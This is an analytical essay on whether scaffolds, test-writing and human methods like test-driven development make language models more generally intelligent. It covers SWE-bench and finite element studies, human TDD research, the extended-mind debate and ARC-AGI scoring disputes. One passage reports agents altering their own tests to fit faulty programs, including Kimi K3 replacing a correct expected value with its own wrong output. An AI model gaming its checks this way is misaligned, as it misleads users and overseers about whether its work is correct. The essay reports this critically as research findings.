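These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so for nearly every issue and again resolved 359, gaining 27 issues and losing 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro resolved five fewer with similar encouragement. When the prompt discouraged new tests, Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 13 fewer and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner nine fewer, while their input text fell by 49.0% and 32.9%, respectively.

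None of the changes in resolved issues was statistically significant. But each model had only one run per prompt, and Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Writing tests could therefore still have a modest benefit, but that benefit would have to justify the large amount of resources it takes.

The experiment doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary. A model that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try a quick command. GPT-5.2 may also have needed less checking than usual on this benchmark, because OpenAI's audit found that the model could recall some of the fixes.

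The test files often served a different purpose from those in TDD. In the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, lines that print a value greatly outnumbered assertions, which check a condition automatically. On the issues it resolved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 prints and five assertions. Programmers also print values to find out how unfamiliar code behaves. Printing gives the model output to inspect, but it doesn't specify in advance what the program should do, as a TDD test does.

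### Feedback or another try?

Early research suggested that outside feedback was crucial. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions, criticise their answers and answer again, without any outside information. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. Some earlier studies that reported improvements had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues also found that having several copies of a model debate an answer did no better than a majority vote among a similar number of independent answers, so the gain from debate could come from the extra answers.

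Programming offers feedback that a mathematics question lacks, because a computer can run the code. An error message shows that something is wrong, but somebody still has to work out why. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing a failed program with using the same amount of computation to generate new ones. According to *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), the gains from repair were often modest once the computation it used was counted, and repair worked better when a stronger model or a human programmer supplied the feedback.

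The budget matters because extra drafts alone can raise the success rate. Suppose each fresh draft has a one-in-five chance of being correct. Five single attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), yet ten drafts will include a correct one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A scaffold that wrote ten drafts and submitted one that passed good tests would seem to turn failure into success without repairing anything. Running the code would still matter, but only for choosing which draft to submit.

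Hamdi and colleagues provide newer evidence from finite element analysis, which engineers use to predict how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations for them together. The study has 17 programming tasks, with five trials of each. Fifteen models wrote programs in a single response, without running any code. Six of them also worked in two scaffolds that let them run and revise their code. SimpleAgent, which the team wrote for the study, only lets a model run Python or submit. OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, also has tools for planning, tracking tasks, browsing the web and delegating work to sub-agents.

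DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most. It succeeded in 32.9% of single-response trials, 44.7% with OpenHands and 65.9% with SimpleAgent. On one task, simulating vibrations in an elastic bar, it went from no successes in five trials to five out of five with SimpleAgent. Running code can clearly be part of a large improvement. But an agent could take up to 200 steps in a trial, while the single-response version got one, and Hamdi and colleagues didn't compare the agents with repeated fresh drafts on the same budget, so even the change from zero to five doesn't fully separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

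The gains were also less dependable than the best scores suggest. Hamdi and colleagues estimated both pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and a stricter measure, the chance that all three do. If a model succeeds in three of five trials, all ten possible sets of three trials include a success, but only one set contains nothing but successes, so the model scores 100% on pass@3 and 10% on the stricter measure. With SimpleAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 70.6% to 80.6% on pass@3 but went from 38.8% to 38.2% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5 improved on both, from 90.6% to 96.5% on pass@3 and from 65.9% to 77.1% on the stricter measure.

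More tools for organising the work didn't generally help. SimpleAgent offers little more than a way to run code, while OpenHands has more of the planning and organising tools that people use on projects. SimpleAgent beat OpenHands on pass@3 for five of the six models, and at lower cost for all six. OpenHands hit a token or time limit in 83 of its 510 trials, compared with nine for SimpleAgent. The two scaffolds also have different prompts and submission rules, so the planning tools may not explain OpenHands' weaker results.

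Since Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4, developers have started training reasoning models to check and revise their work before they answer, so a single response can contain much of what a scaffold once had to prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 87.1% of the finite element trials without running anything. The GPT-4 result is therefore a poor guide to how well current models can review an answer. But a model's mistake can still carry over into its own check, as Konstantinou and colleagues found with models from 2025 and 2026.

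### When the tests share the mistake

Hamdi and colleagues had the same 15 models write tests, again in a single response. A test counted as valid if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing programs, but on average only 49.9% of the test cases it wrote in a trial were valid. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in only 54.1% of its programming trials but came third at writing tests, with 74.3%.

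The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that testing is harder for Fable than programming. But the different rankings count against the rule that any model able to write a program can also write a good check for it. They also give some reason to doubt AlphaCodium's premise that useful tests are easier for a model to produce than correct programs. The premise may hold for short contest problems, where a test is one input and its output, but not for engineering calculations.

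Agents in the study sometimes passed their own tests and still submitted wrong programs. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 completed submissions that failed the independent evaluation. In 73.1% of these submissions, the tests left out relevant conditions. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general signs of correctness, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also show. In 28.5%, the tests and the program shared an unchecked assumption or error. For example, Kimi K3 misread what a material parameter meant and used the same misreading to work out the expected results. Its program passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

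In another 12.0% of the failures, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the program. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output, which is the shortcut Beck warns programmers against. (The categories overlap, and language models assigned them, with all three judges agreeing completely in only 104 cases. The percentages describe failed submissions and don't show how often these habits occur in successful ones.)

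These failures led the researchers to try a scaffold with separate coder and tester roles. The coder writes the program, and the tester writes tests from the task description without seeing the source code. The tester can run the program, keeps its tests from one version to the next, sends written comments to the coder, and decides when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance of three successes in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for single responses from Astra and 79.4% for single responses from Fable.

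In one run with the roles reversed, Fable's first program matched a known solution to a simple case almost exactly, but Astra's tests on other shapes and loads found failures. Fable corrected part of the calculation in response to Astra's comments. Further tests showed that shifting the whole structure sideways moved an interior point to the wrong place. Fable traced this error to a faulty derivative and fixed it, and the third version passed the independent evaluation.

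That run shows how an independent tester can help, but the overall comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence. Neither Astra nor Fable worked alone in SimpleAgent, so the gain also includes the effects of running code, taking more steps and combining two models. Skill at writing tests doesn't neatly explain the results either, because the better pairing used Fable, the weaker test-writer, as its tester. That pairing had six failures in 85 trials against ten for the reverse pairing, a small difference that could be chance. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend a comparison with single agents on the same budget.

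### Does test-first work for people?

Separating causes has been a similar problem in studies of human programmers. George and Williams (2003), in *An Initial Investigation of Test Driven Development in Industry*, had 24 professionals work in pairs on a small program. The pairs using TDD, who wrote tests before code, produced programs that passed 18% more of the researchers' tests, but they took 16% longer. The other pairs were supposed to write tests after their code, but many never wrote adequate ones. The difference in results could therefore come from how much the pairs tested as well as from when they wrote the tests.

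Larger projects showed more impressive results. Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues (2008), in *Realizing Quality Improvement Through Test Driven Development*, studied three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM. The density of defects found before release was 40% to 90% lower than in similar projects that didn't use TDD, and managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. The teams weren't randomly assigned to TDD, so differences in staff, management or the projects themselves may have contributed. The results are good evidence that TDD can accompany high-quality work in real companies, but weaker evidence that writing tests before code caused that quality.

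The advantage of writing tests before code largely disappeared when researchers made sure that both groups wrote tests. Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2016) repeated an earlier experiment with 21 graduate students who used both approaches. *An External Replication on the Effects of Test-driven Development Using a Multi-site Blind Analysis Approach* reports no significant difference between test-first and test-last work in code quality, productivity or testing effort. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

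*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), by Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, comes closer to explaining why TDD might help. They observed 39 professionals working on small tasks and measured how long each step was, how regular the steps were, how often tests came first and how much people tidied their code. Short, regular steps were associated with better quality and productivity, while the order of tests and code made no important difference. These associations don't prove that short steps caused the better work, and small tasks may not show benefits that appear over years of maintenance. But it's plausible that TDD's earlier successes came from getting people to test at all and to work in small steps.

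### What "matching a human strategy" can mean

A scaffold can match a human strategy by having the model go through the same steps. The TDD instructions in the experiment by Alonso and colleagues asked the model to do this, and it resolved no more issues than before. If the order of steps matters little even for people, there is no strong reason to expect it to help a model.

The reasons for the steps of TDD may not all apply to models. One reason for writing tests first is that people who leave testing until the end often skip it. This matters much less for models, because a scaffold can make them write tests at any stage. Another reason is that people are poor judges of programs they have just written. Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar weakness in models. The separate coder and tester address it but depart from the steps of TDD, since the tester can write new tests after seeing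 how a program behaves. Working in small steps also seems to help people, but AlphaCodium and TDFlow provide little evidence about whether it would help models, because neither builds a program one behaviour at a time.

A system can also match people's results without working the way they do. GPT-5.2 resolved almost as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5 while hardly ever writing a test file, and a benchmark that checks only the final patch gives it full credit. Morris and colleagues define general intelligence by what a system can do, so for them matching results is enough. But this kind of match is the weakest evidence of whether the system would cope with a different task.

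The principles behind a human method look more likely to generalize than its specific steps. "Write a failing test before the code" applies only to programming, but "have someone check the work without seeing how it was done" could also apply to a proof, a budget or a medical diagnosis. It is an open question whether a scaffold built on that principle would help across such different tasks. In the finite element study, Hamdi and colleagues, not the models, examined the failures and decided to hide the code from the tester.

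## Should the model be judged alone, or together with its scaffold?

Anyone judging the intelligence of the coder-and-tester system has to decide whether to judge the model alone or with its scaffold, and whether the designers' ideas count, such as the idea of hiding the code. Someone who only wants to know what the system can do may not care who had that idea.

### Why the scaffold might count

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about people. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two visitors to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say that if we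 would call a process part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also do so when it happens outside.

By that rule, a system that retrieves an earlier finding from a notes file remembers it. But Clark and Chalmers attach conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. They add, less firmly, that he accepted each entry himself at some point. A notes file that a model writes and rereads on every job comes close to meeting these conditions. A set of worked examples that an engineer wrote for one benchmark does not, because the model had no part in writing it and has it only for that test.

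Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001) that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. Even if they are right, there is still a practical case for judging the model together with its scaffold, because people also depend on tools. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), the researcher eggsyntax gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but is extremely hard to play in one's head. If we let a person use pencil and paper and still call the result human reasoning, it seems unfair to deny a machine the equivalent.

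In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), Seth Herd, who spent about two decades researching cognitive psychology and neuroscience, compared a language model to a person with an excellent automatic command of language but no executive function or episodic memory. Executive function is how the brain directs its own work, such as by splitting a goal into parts or noticing that a plan has failed. Episodic memory is memory of particular experiences. Herd argued that a chatbot's user supplies the executive function by setting the goal, judging the answer and deciding whether to try another prompt.

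AutoGPT, a scaffold from 2023, moved some of that work into software. A scripted prompt had the model divide the user's goal into subgoals. The scaffold prompted the model to judge whether it had achieved each one, then tried again or moved on. It also saved earlier steps as text, searched them for passages that resembled the current situation, and pasted these back into the model's input. Herd thought such parts would strengthen one another. For instance, if a system failed to order a hairbrush online, it could work out which step had gone wrong and search its memory for similar orders rather than for anything about hairbrushes.

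If Herd is right, testing the model alone is a bit like testing a person's language areas without the rest of the brain. But a component can have a psychological name without doing the job well. Herd himself noted that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or wandered off its task, and he compared the wandering to the effects of damage to the front of the human brain. A year later, eggsyntax described the results of such scaffolds as underwhelming. Herd also wrote that a model without a scaffold could not consider a decision in several ways before making it, which is no longer a good description of models trained to reason before they answer.

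Others doubt that there is a real boundary between the model and its scaffold. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, points out that "language model" used to mean any probabilistic function from text to text, not just a neural network. A program that takes in text, calls a network a dozen times and returns text also fits that definition. Zhang's own "recursive language models" are scaffolds in which a network can run code and call itself, which is meant to let the system handle almost unlimited amounts of text. Zhang expects that the language models people use in the near future will be what we now call scaffolds.

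This is a good reason not to assume that the thing being tested ends where the network does. Users already buy products without knowing how many calls to a network each answer takes. But we can't use Zhang's definition to measure how much intelligence a function has, because it also covers a program that looks up every reply in a table.

### Why it might not

Ned Block imagined a table like that in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a typed test of, say, an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that all the intelligence it shows is the programmers'.

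Nobody could build this machine, because there are far too many conversations. Block only needs it to be possible in principle, since he is arguing against the idea that intelligent behaviour is enough to make something intelligent. If he is right, we have to know how a system produces its answers before we can credit it with intelligence.

The contents of a scaffold don't always support the sceptics' view, though. AlphaCodium contains no stored solutions to contest problems, so the model has to produce something new at every stage. When GPT-5.2 recalled fixes from SWE-bench, it acted more like Block's table than AlphaCodium's scaffold does.

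Chollet puts a similar concern into a formula. A simplified version of his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency is

*I* = the average, over many tasks, of (*S* × *G*) / (*P* + *E*).

- *S* is the skill that the system reaches on a task.
- *G* is the generalisation difficulty, roughly how much of the solution the system has to work out for itself because its practice on the task didn't reveal it.
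- *P* is its priors, meaning the relevant knowledge it had before it started practising.
- *E* is its experience, meaning the relevant information it gained from practice.

(The full version also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of practice.)

If we judge the system as a whole, a designer's procedure adds to *P*. Assuming *G* stays the same, the scaffold counts as progress only if it raises skill by a larger factor than it raises *P* + *E*. In the invented example from earlier, a scaffold raised a model's score from 40 to 55 problems out of 100, a 37.5% increase in skill. If the procedure increases *P* + *E* from 8 units to 10, *I* rises by 10%. If it increases *P* + *E* from 8 to 12, *I* falls by about 8%, although the system still solves 15 more problems.

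Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, because he defines its quantities in terms of the shortest possible programs, and no general method can find those. The formula is still useful for showing what we would need to know. It doesn't support judging the model alone, though people sometimes assume it does, because the denominator also includes experience. A model that has practised on millions of programming problems therefore needs its score reduced too, and that reduction could be larger than the one for the scaffold.

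Chollet thinks the AI critics who are often accused of moving the goalposts had a point. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it, but with a chess program, the builders may have done the learning. He adds that performance on a task is a perfectly good measure if all we want is to get that task done.

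The objection to "capability contortions" is different because it concerns the weakness that a workaround compensates for, regardless of who arranged the workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore test narrow abilities separately, instead of relying on general tasks that a system might solve through "compensatory strategies".

How much a workaround changes the verdict depends partly on how we combine the ability scores. Hendrycks and colleagues use a plain average, so GPT-5 could reach 57% while scoring zero for storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain and compares several ways of combining the scores. One method that penalizes gaps is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero.

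If we accepted a notes file as memory and gave GPT-5 half marks for it, its plain average would rise from 57% to 62%, and its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 57%. The definition doesn't clearly settle whether a notes file should count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition never states whether performance that depends on prompting is meant to be enough.

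Otto's notebook is also a workaround for a missing ability, so the objection can't be to workarounds as such. The concern about brittleness is easier to defend because we can test it. We could ask a system in the afternoon about something from the morning that had not seemed worth writing down. A person would often remember it, but a system that depends on its notes would fail, even if it had done well on the questions its designers expected.

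### Learning a method and being given one

One reply to the comparison with human tools is that people learn a method once and then decide when to use it. A child who learns to check a division by multiplying back can do the same with a restaurant bill thirty years later, or skip the check when a rough answer will do. The model in AlphaCodium can't skip writing tests, even when a problem is trivial, and after the run it is no more likely to write them than before.

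Two of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list show this difference. "Procedural association" is the ability to learn a sequence of steps, retain it, and carry it out later when given its name. "Personalization adherence" includes applying a correction consistently over time without a reminder. Both belong to long-term memory storage, the ability that GPT-5 lacked.

But other people design schooling too. The child didn't invent division or the check, and a teacher decided when the class would practise it. Adults also follow procedures they didn't write or choose. Pilots work through checklists before take-off, including items they might have left out, and nobody takes this as evidence that pilots can't think. So it can't be enough to say that somebody else designed the method.

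I think the comparison with schooling holds on this point but fails once the lessons stop. The pupil keeps the method after leaving, while the model loses it when someone removes the scaffold. A fixed pipeline is more like a tutor who stays beside the pupil and announces each step. The pupil may still do difficult work, and deserves credit for it, but we learn little about whether the pupil would have known what to do next without the tutor.

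This counts against fixed pipelines much more than against scaffolds in general. The minimal scaffold that Chen and colleagues used let each model run code and choose whether to write tests, much as a person with a computer can.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

A June 2024 result on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles shows how people can agree about what a system did and still disagree about whose intelligence it showed. Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 to test his idea of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic knowledge close to what people are born with, so that extra study would not give anyone an advantage.

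Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, describes his method in her newsletter post *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024).

1. Greenblatt wrote a prompt about as long as a 50-page thesis. It showed each grid as an image and as text in several forms, listed the differences between grids, and included examples of step-by-step reasoning that he had written by hand.
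2. GPT-4o responded with a Python program meant to carry out the hidden rule. The scaffold repeated the request until it had about 5,000 programs for a single puzzle.
3. The scaffold ran the programs on the example grids and picked the 12 most promising. It showed GPT-4o how their output differed from the correct output, and collected about 3,000 revised programs.
4. The programs that got the examples right "voted" on the new grid, and the scaffold submitted the three most popular answers.

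The example grids served the same purpose as the public tests in AlphaCodium. Greenblatt first reported about 50% on a sample of 100 published puzzles. His colleague Buck Shlegeris announced this as a large improvement on the previous record of 34%, but others soon pointed out that the record came from a different, unpublished set. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) later reported official scores for the method of 43% on a set that the organisers had not published and 42% on a public one. GPT-4o prompted directly scored 5% and 9% on the same sets.

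These scores are out of date, since newer models solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without a search of this kind. The arguments over the result are still more relevant than the scores.

Mitchell thought that the method violated the spirit of the challenge. It needed a lot of computation and human work on the prompts, and she wasn't sure it did any abstraction. She compared it to computer chess, where a program searches enormous numbers of positions, while a good human player understands the kind of position and considers only a few moves. She argued that the better someone is at abstraction, the less they have to search.

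Another critic wrote that the intelligence had come from Greenblatt and not from GPT-4o. Egg Syntax proposed testing this claim by putting a less capable model in the same scaffold. If the intelligence were all Greenblatt's, that model should do just as well. Egg Syntax expected an older or smaller model to do much worse, which would mean that a substantial part of the performance comes from the model. AlphaCodium's results fit that expectation, since the same procedure worked much better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

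I find this convincing as a reply to "all the intelligence was Greenblatt's", but it gives no way to divide the credit. GPT-4o alone scored 5% on the unpublished set, and the two together scored 43%. If we start with the model and add the scaffold, the scaffold contributes 38 points. If we start with the scaffold, it scores nothing because it has no programs to run, and the model then contributes all 43. We could average the two and give the model 24 points and the scaffold 19, but this would only be a convention. Greenblatt split the credit between himself and GPT-4o, and said the method would not have worked at all without a model of about that strength.

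Swapping models also can't show what the model contributed. A model that correctly inferred the hidden rules would still fail in this scaffold if it wrote poor Python, while one that wrote fluent Python might succeed by producing many plausible guesses and letting the scaffold find the right one.

Egg Syntax also accused Chollet of inconsistency. Chollet had said in a podcast that he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year, and that if one did, we would have to look at how it was done. Egg Syntax replied that if the puzzles measure real intelligence, high scores should count, and if they don't, low scores shouldn't count against models.

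Chollet can answer the complaint with his definition, which divides skill by preparation. That ratio is low when a well-prepared system fails, and it can also be low when a system succeeds only because of enormous preparation. So a failure can be informative even where a success isn't. The complaint still has some force, though, because a test is of little use to the people trying to pass it if they can find out only afterwards which ways of passing count.

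The MindsAI team, which led the contest's private rankings at the time, generated many variations on the training puzzles and trained a language model on them, according to Mitchell. For each new puzzle, it trained the model further on variations of that puzzle's examples. By the time Mitchell wrote, MindsAI had also reached 43%, though on a different set of puzzles from Greenblatt's. In Chollet's terms, Greenblatt had mainly added priors, while MindsAI had mainly added experience. A rule that credits only the model would discount Greenblatt's prompts but give MindsAI full credit for its training, even though both had prepared for this one kind of puzzle.

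### Ability that was already there

An intermediate view is that a scaffold mostly reveals ability the model already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* quotes his description of it as "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools". Tools can add a new ability, as a calculator does for a person, whereas unlocking is more like giving someone a quiet room in which to use an ability they already had. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* says that Greenblatt's result raised the possibility that the best models might already have the understanding to solve the puzzles if somebody "poked and prodded" them enough.

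This reading fits Greenblatt's method fairly well, because GPT-4o wrote every program and the scaffold contained no solutions. If one program in a thousand is correct for some puzzle, 2,048 attempts will include a correct program about 87% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 0.87). A program that typed random characters would not produce a correct program in the lifetime of the universe. So even one success in a thousand takes real, though very unreliable, ability.

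We can judge how unreliable the model is by how much searching it needs. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contest, says that Greenblatt reached 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that reaching 85% this way would take about 100 million programs per puzzle. That is nearly 16 doublings for another 42 percentage points, or less than three points per doubling. At some point, a model needs so many attempts that it is odd to say it could solve the puzzle all along.

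The scaffold also has to pick out the right program. In ARC, the example grids make this possible, although a program can fit the examples and still be wrong about the new grid. ARC Prize compared Greenblatt's results with those of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and observed that accuracy should keep rising with more computation as long as the search has an external check that contains the answer. For a question without such a check, like whether a business plan is sound, the scaffold could not pick out the one good answer in a thousand.

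In June 2024, eggsyntax saw Greenblatt's result as some evidence that scaffolds and tools could make up for models' weakness at general reasoning, by which eggsyntax meant careful step-by-step thinking in unfamiliar situations. Eggsyntax gave a 10% chance that models on their own would reach 85% on ARC before hybrid methods like Greenblatt's did, and a 60% chance that the next generation of models could reach 85% with Python and a simple loop.

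Eggsyntax's mind was changed by results from o1-preview, an early version of o1, which reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of problems about rearranging stacks of blocks, compared with a previous best of 57.6%. When the problems were disguised with unfamiliar words, it solved 52.8%, while earlier models had solved at most 4.3%. It also scored 21.2% on public ARC puzzles, up from GPT-4o's 9% but still only half of what GPT-4o had achieved in Greenblatt's scaffold. Eggsyntax concluded that models were probably capable of general reasoning, and raised the two estimates to 20% and 75%.

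Eggsyntax concedes in a footnote to the update that the comparison isn't quite fair, because o1-preview uses much more computation per answer than earlier models did, as Greenblatt's method does. Eggsyntax didn't think this mattered, since the question was whether language models could do general reasoning at all. That is reasonable for that question, but Chollet's question is what resources the reasoning requires. A model that has learned to search before it answers has no visible scaffold, but somebody still had to supply the training that taught it to search.

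One reader who replied to the update didn't mind whether deliberate reasoning came from training or a scaffold, as long as the whole system could do it. The reader had expected scaffolds to produce it by prompting a model through the steps, but no longer thought this would be easy. People leave out most of the steps when they write down their reasoning, even in textbooks, so models had seen too few examples to follow. The reader guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 on artificial examples that spelled out the steps.

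## What did the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores show?

Egg Syntax had complained that people could find out only afterwards which ways of passing an ARC test counted. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it published its rules about scaffolds in advance. Those rules changed within six months. In September, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two official scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between them was how much the scaffold let the model remember.

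### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the player has never seen. As ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

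In an invented example, one key moves a blue square to the right. The square turns red when it crosses a red cell, and a wall further on lets only red squares through. The player has to discover these rules by experimenting and remember them, because later levels combine them.

ARC Prize paid ten members of the public to try each candidate game, and considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. It published 25 games as a demonstration, uses another 55 (the semi-private set) to test companies' models, and keeps 55 more for its own competition.

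A system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. For one level,

*score* = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of moves the system makes and *h* is the human baseline. ARC Prize sets the baseline by ranking the people who finished the level and taking someone in the upper middle, such as the third best of five. If *h* is 10 and the system takes 100 moves, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it takes 20 moves, it scores 25%. Only moves in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. (To save money, ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human count, so in practice it would cut off the 100-move attempt at about 50 moves.)

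Later levels count more. In a five-level game the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. The overall score is the average over all games.

The forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's Shortform* that squaring punishes below-human play for no reason. ARC Prize does give a reason: without squaring, a system that took twice as many moves as a person would still get half marks. But squaring makes changes in the score hard to interpret. If a system cuts its moves from 27 to 16 on a level that takes a person 10, its score nearly triples, from 14% to 39%, although it used only about 40% fewer moves.

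### The rules at launch

ARC Prize wanted its official leaderboard to help the public judge how close the leading models are to human-level general intelligence, which it describes as the ability to handle problems a system was not specifically designed or trained for. It therefore announced that official scores would not use a scaffold. Every model got no tools and the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

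ARC Prize's test setup was still technically a scaffold, because a program had to show the model each screen, carry out its moves and decide how much of the history to keep. ARC Prize kept this program plain and the same for everyone, but how much history it kept turned out to matter a great deal.

The rules were meant to exclude two kinds of preparation. First, a team that has seen the public games can write their solutions into a scaffold. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a scaffold that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on the public games, which makes it a small working version of Block's lookup machine. Second, a team can prepare for this type of game by writing advice about how to explore grid puzzles or by training a model on many games built to resemble them. ARC Prize said that it did not want to measure the human intelligence that went into designing such a system.

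Scaffolds built for the games went on a separate community leaderboard, where teams report their own scores. ARC Prize said that better scaffolds let people automate more tasks, which has economic value but is not necessarily progress toward AGI. It also warned against treating community scores as evidence of such progress. The community leaderboard is thus closer to the economic standard for general intelligence, and the official one is closer to Chollet's.

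The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the first day, a company named Symbolica announced 36%, using a scaffold in which one instance of a model delegates work to others and receives short summaries back. In *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News user, lairv, passed on the makers' claim that the scaffold was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied in the same discussion, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Delegating work and summarising results could help with almost any long task, so a scaffold's general design may not show whether it is task-specific, and someone has to read its prompts to find out.

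### The Duke scaffold

ARC Prize supported its policy with an experiment. Before the launch, it had researchers build scaffolds for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a scaffold that let the model run Python code to search its past moves for what it needed, because a record of 64-by-64 screens soon fills the space a model has for input.

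On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without it.

Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% on TR87 with the scaffold shows that it could interpret the screens and reply in the required format, so difficulty with either does not explain why it scored nothing without the scaffold. One success is enough to establish this, but two games are far too few to support ARC Prize's other conclusion, that the performance of such scaffolds on games their designers have seen does not carry over to unseen games, "much less to novel domains". The two games also illustrate that conclusion poorly, because TR87 is not among the three games that ARC Prize lists as targets. By ARC Prize's own account, then, the scaffold succeeded on a game that its designers had not seen. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches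 untrained humans* describes TR87 as a "known environment" and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, but the list of target games gives no basis for the distinction.

TR87 may have resembled one of the target games, which would still partly support ARC Prize's conclusion. But Opus 4.6 might have failed at BP35 with any general scaffold, in which case its score of zero would be due to the model rather than the scaffold.

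The average over all the games is more informative. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a scaffold by the same Duke researchers, which uses search and Python scripts on the record of each game, at 50.2% on the 25 public games. Full marks on the three target games would add only 12 points to that average, so the scaffold must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. The team reported this score itself, and may have improved the scaffold after the test that ARC Prize describes. Still, scoring 43% on games outside its targets means the scaffold carries over to unseen games to some extent, at least within ARC-AGI-3. Nobody in this experiment tried it on a different kind of task, which would be necessary to support the claim about novel domains.

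Better support for ARC Prize's caution came from its competition, which scores entries on private games. In its report on the first milestone prize, ARC Prize (2026) describes a winning entrant who found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. The entrant's best run had all the extra machinery they had added switched off.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published by OpenAI on 29 July 2026, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to the official scaffold.

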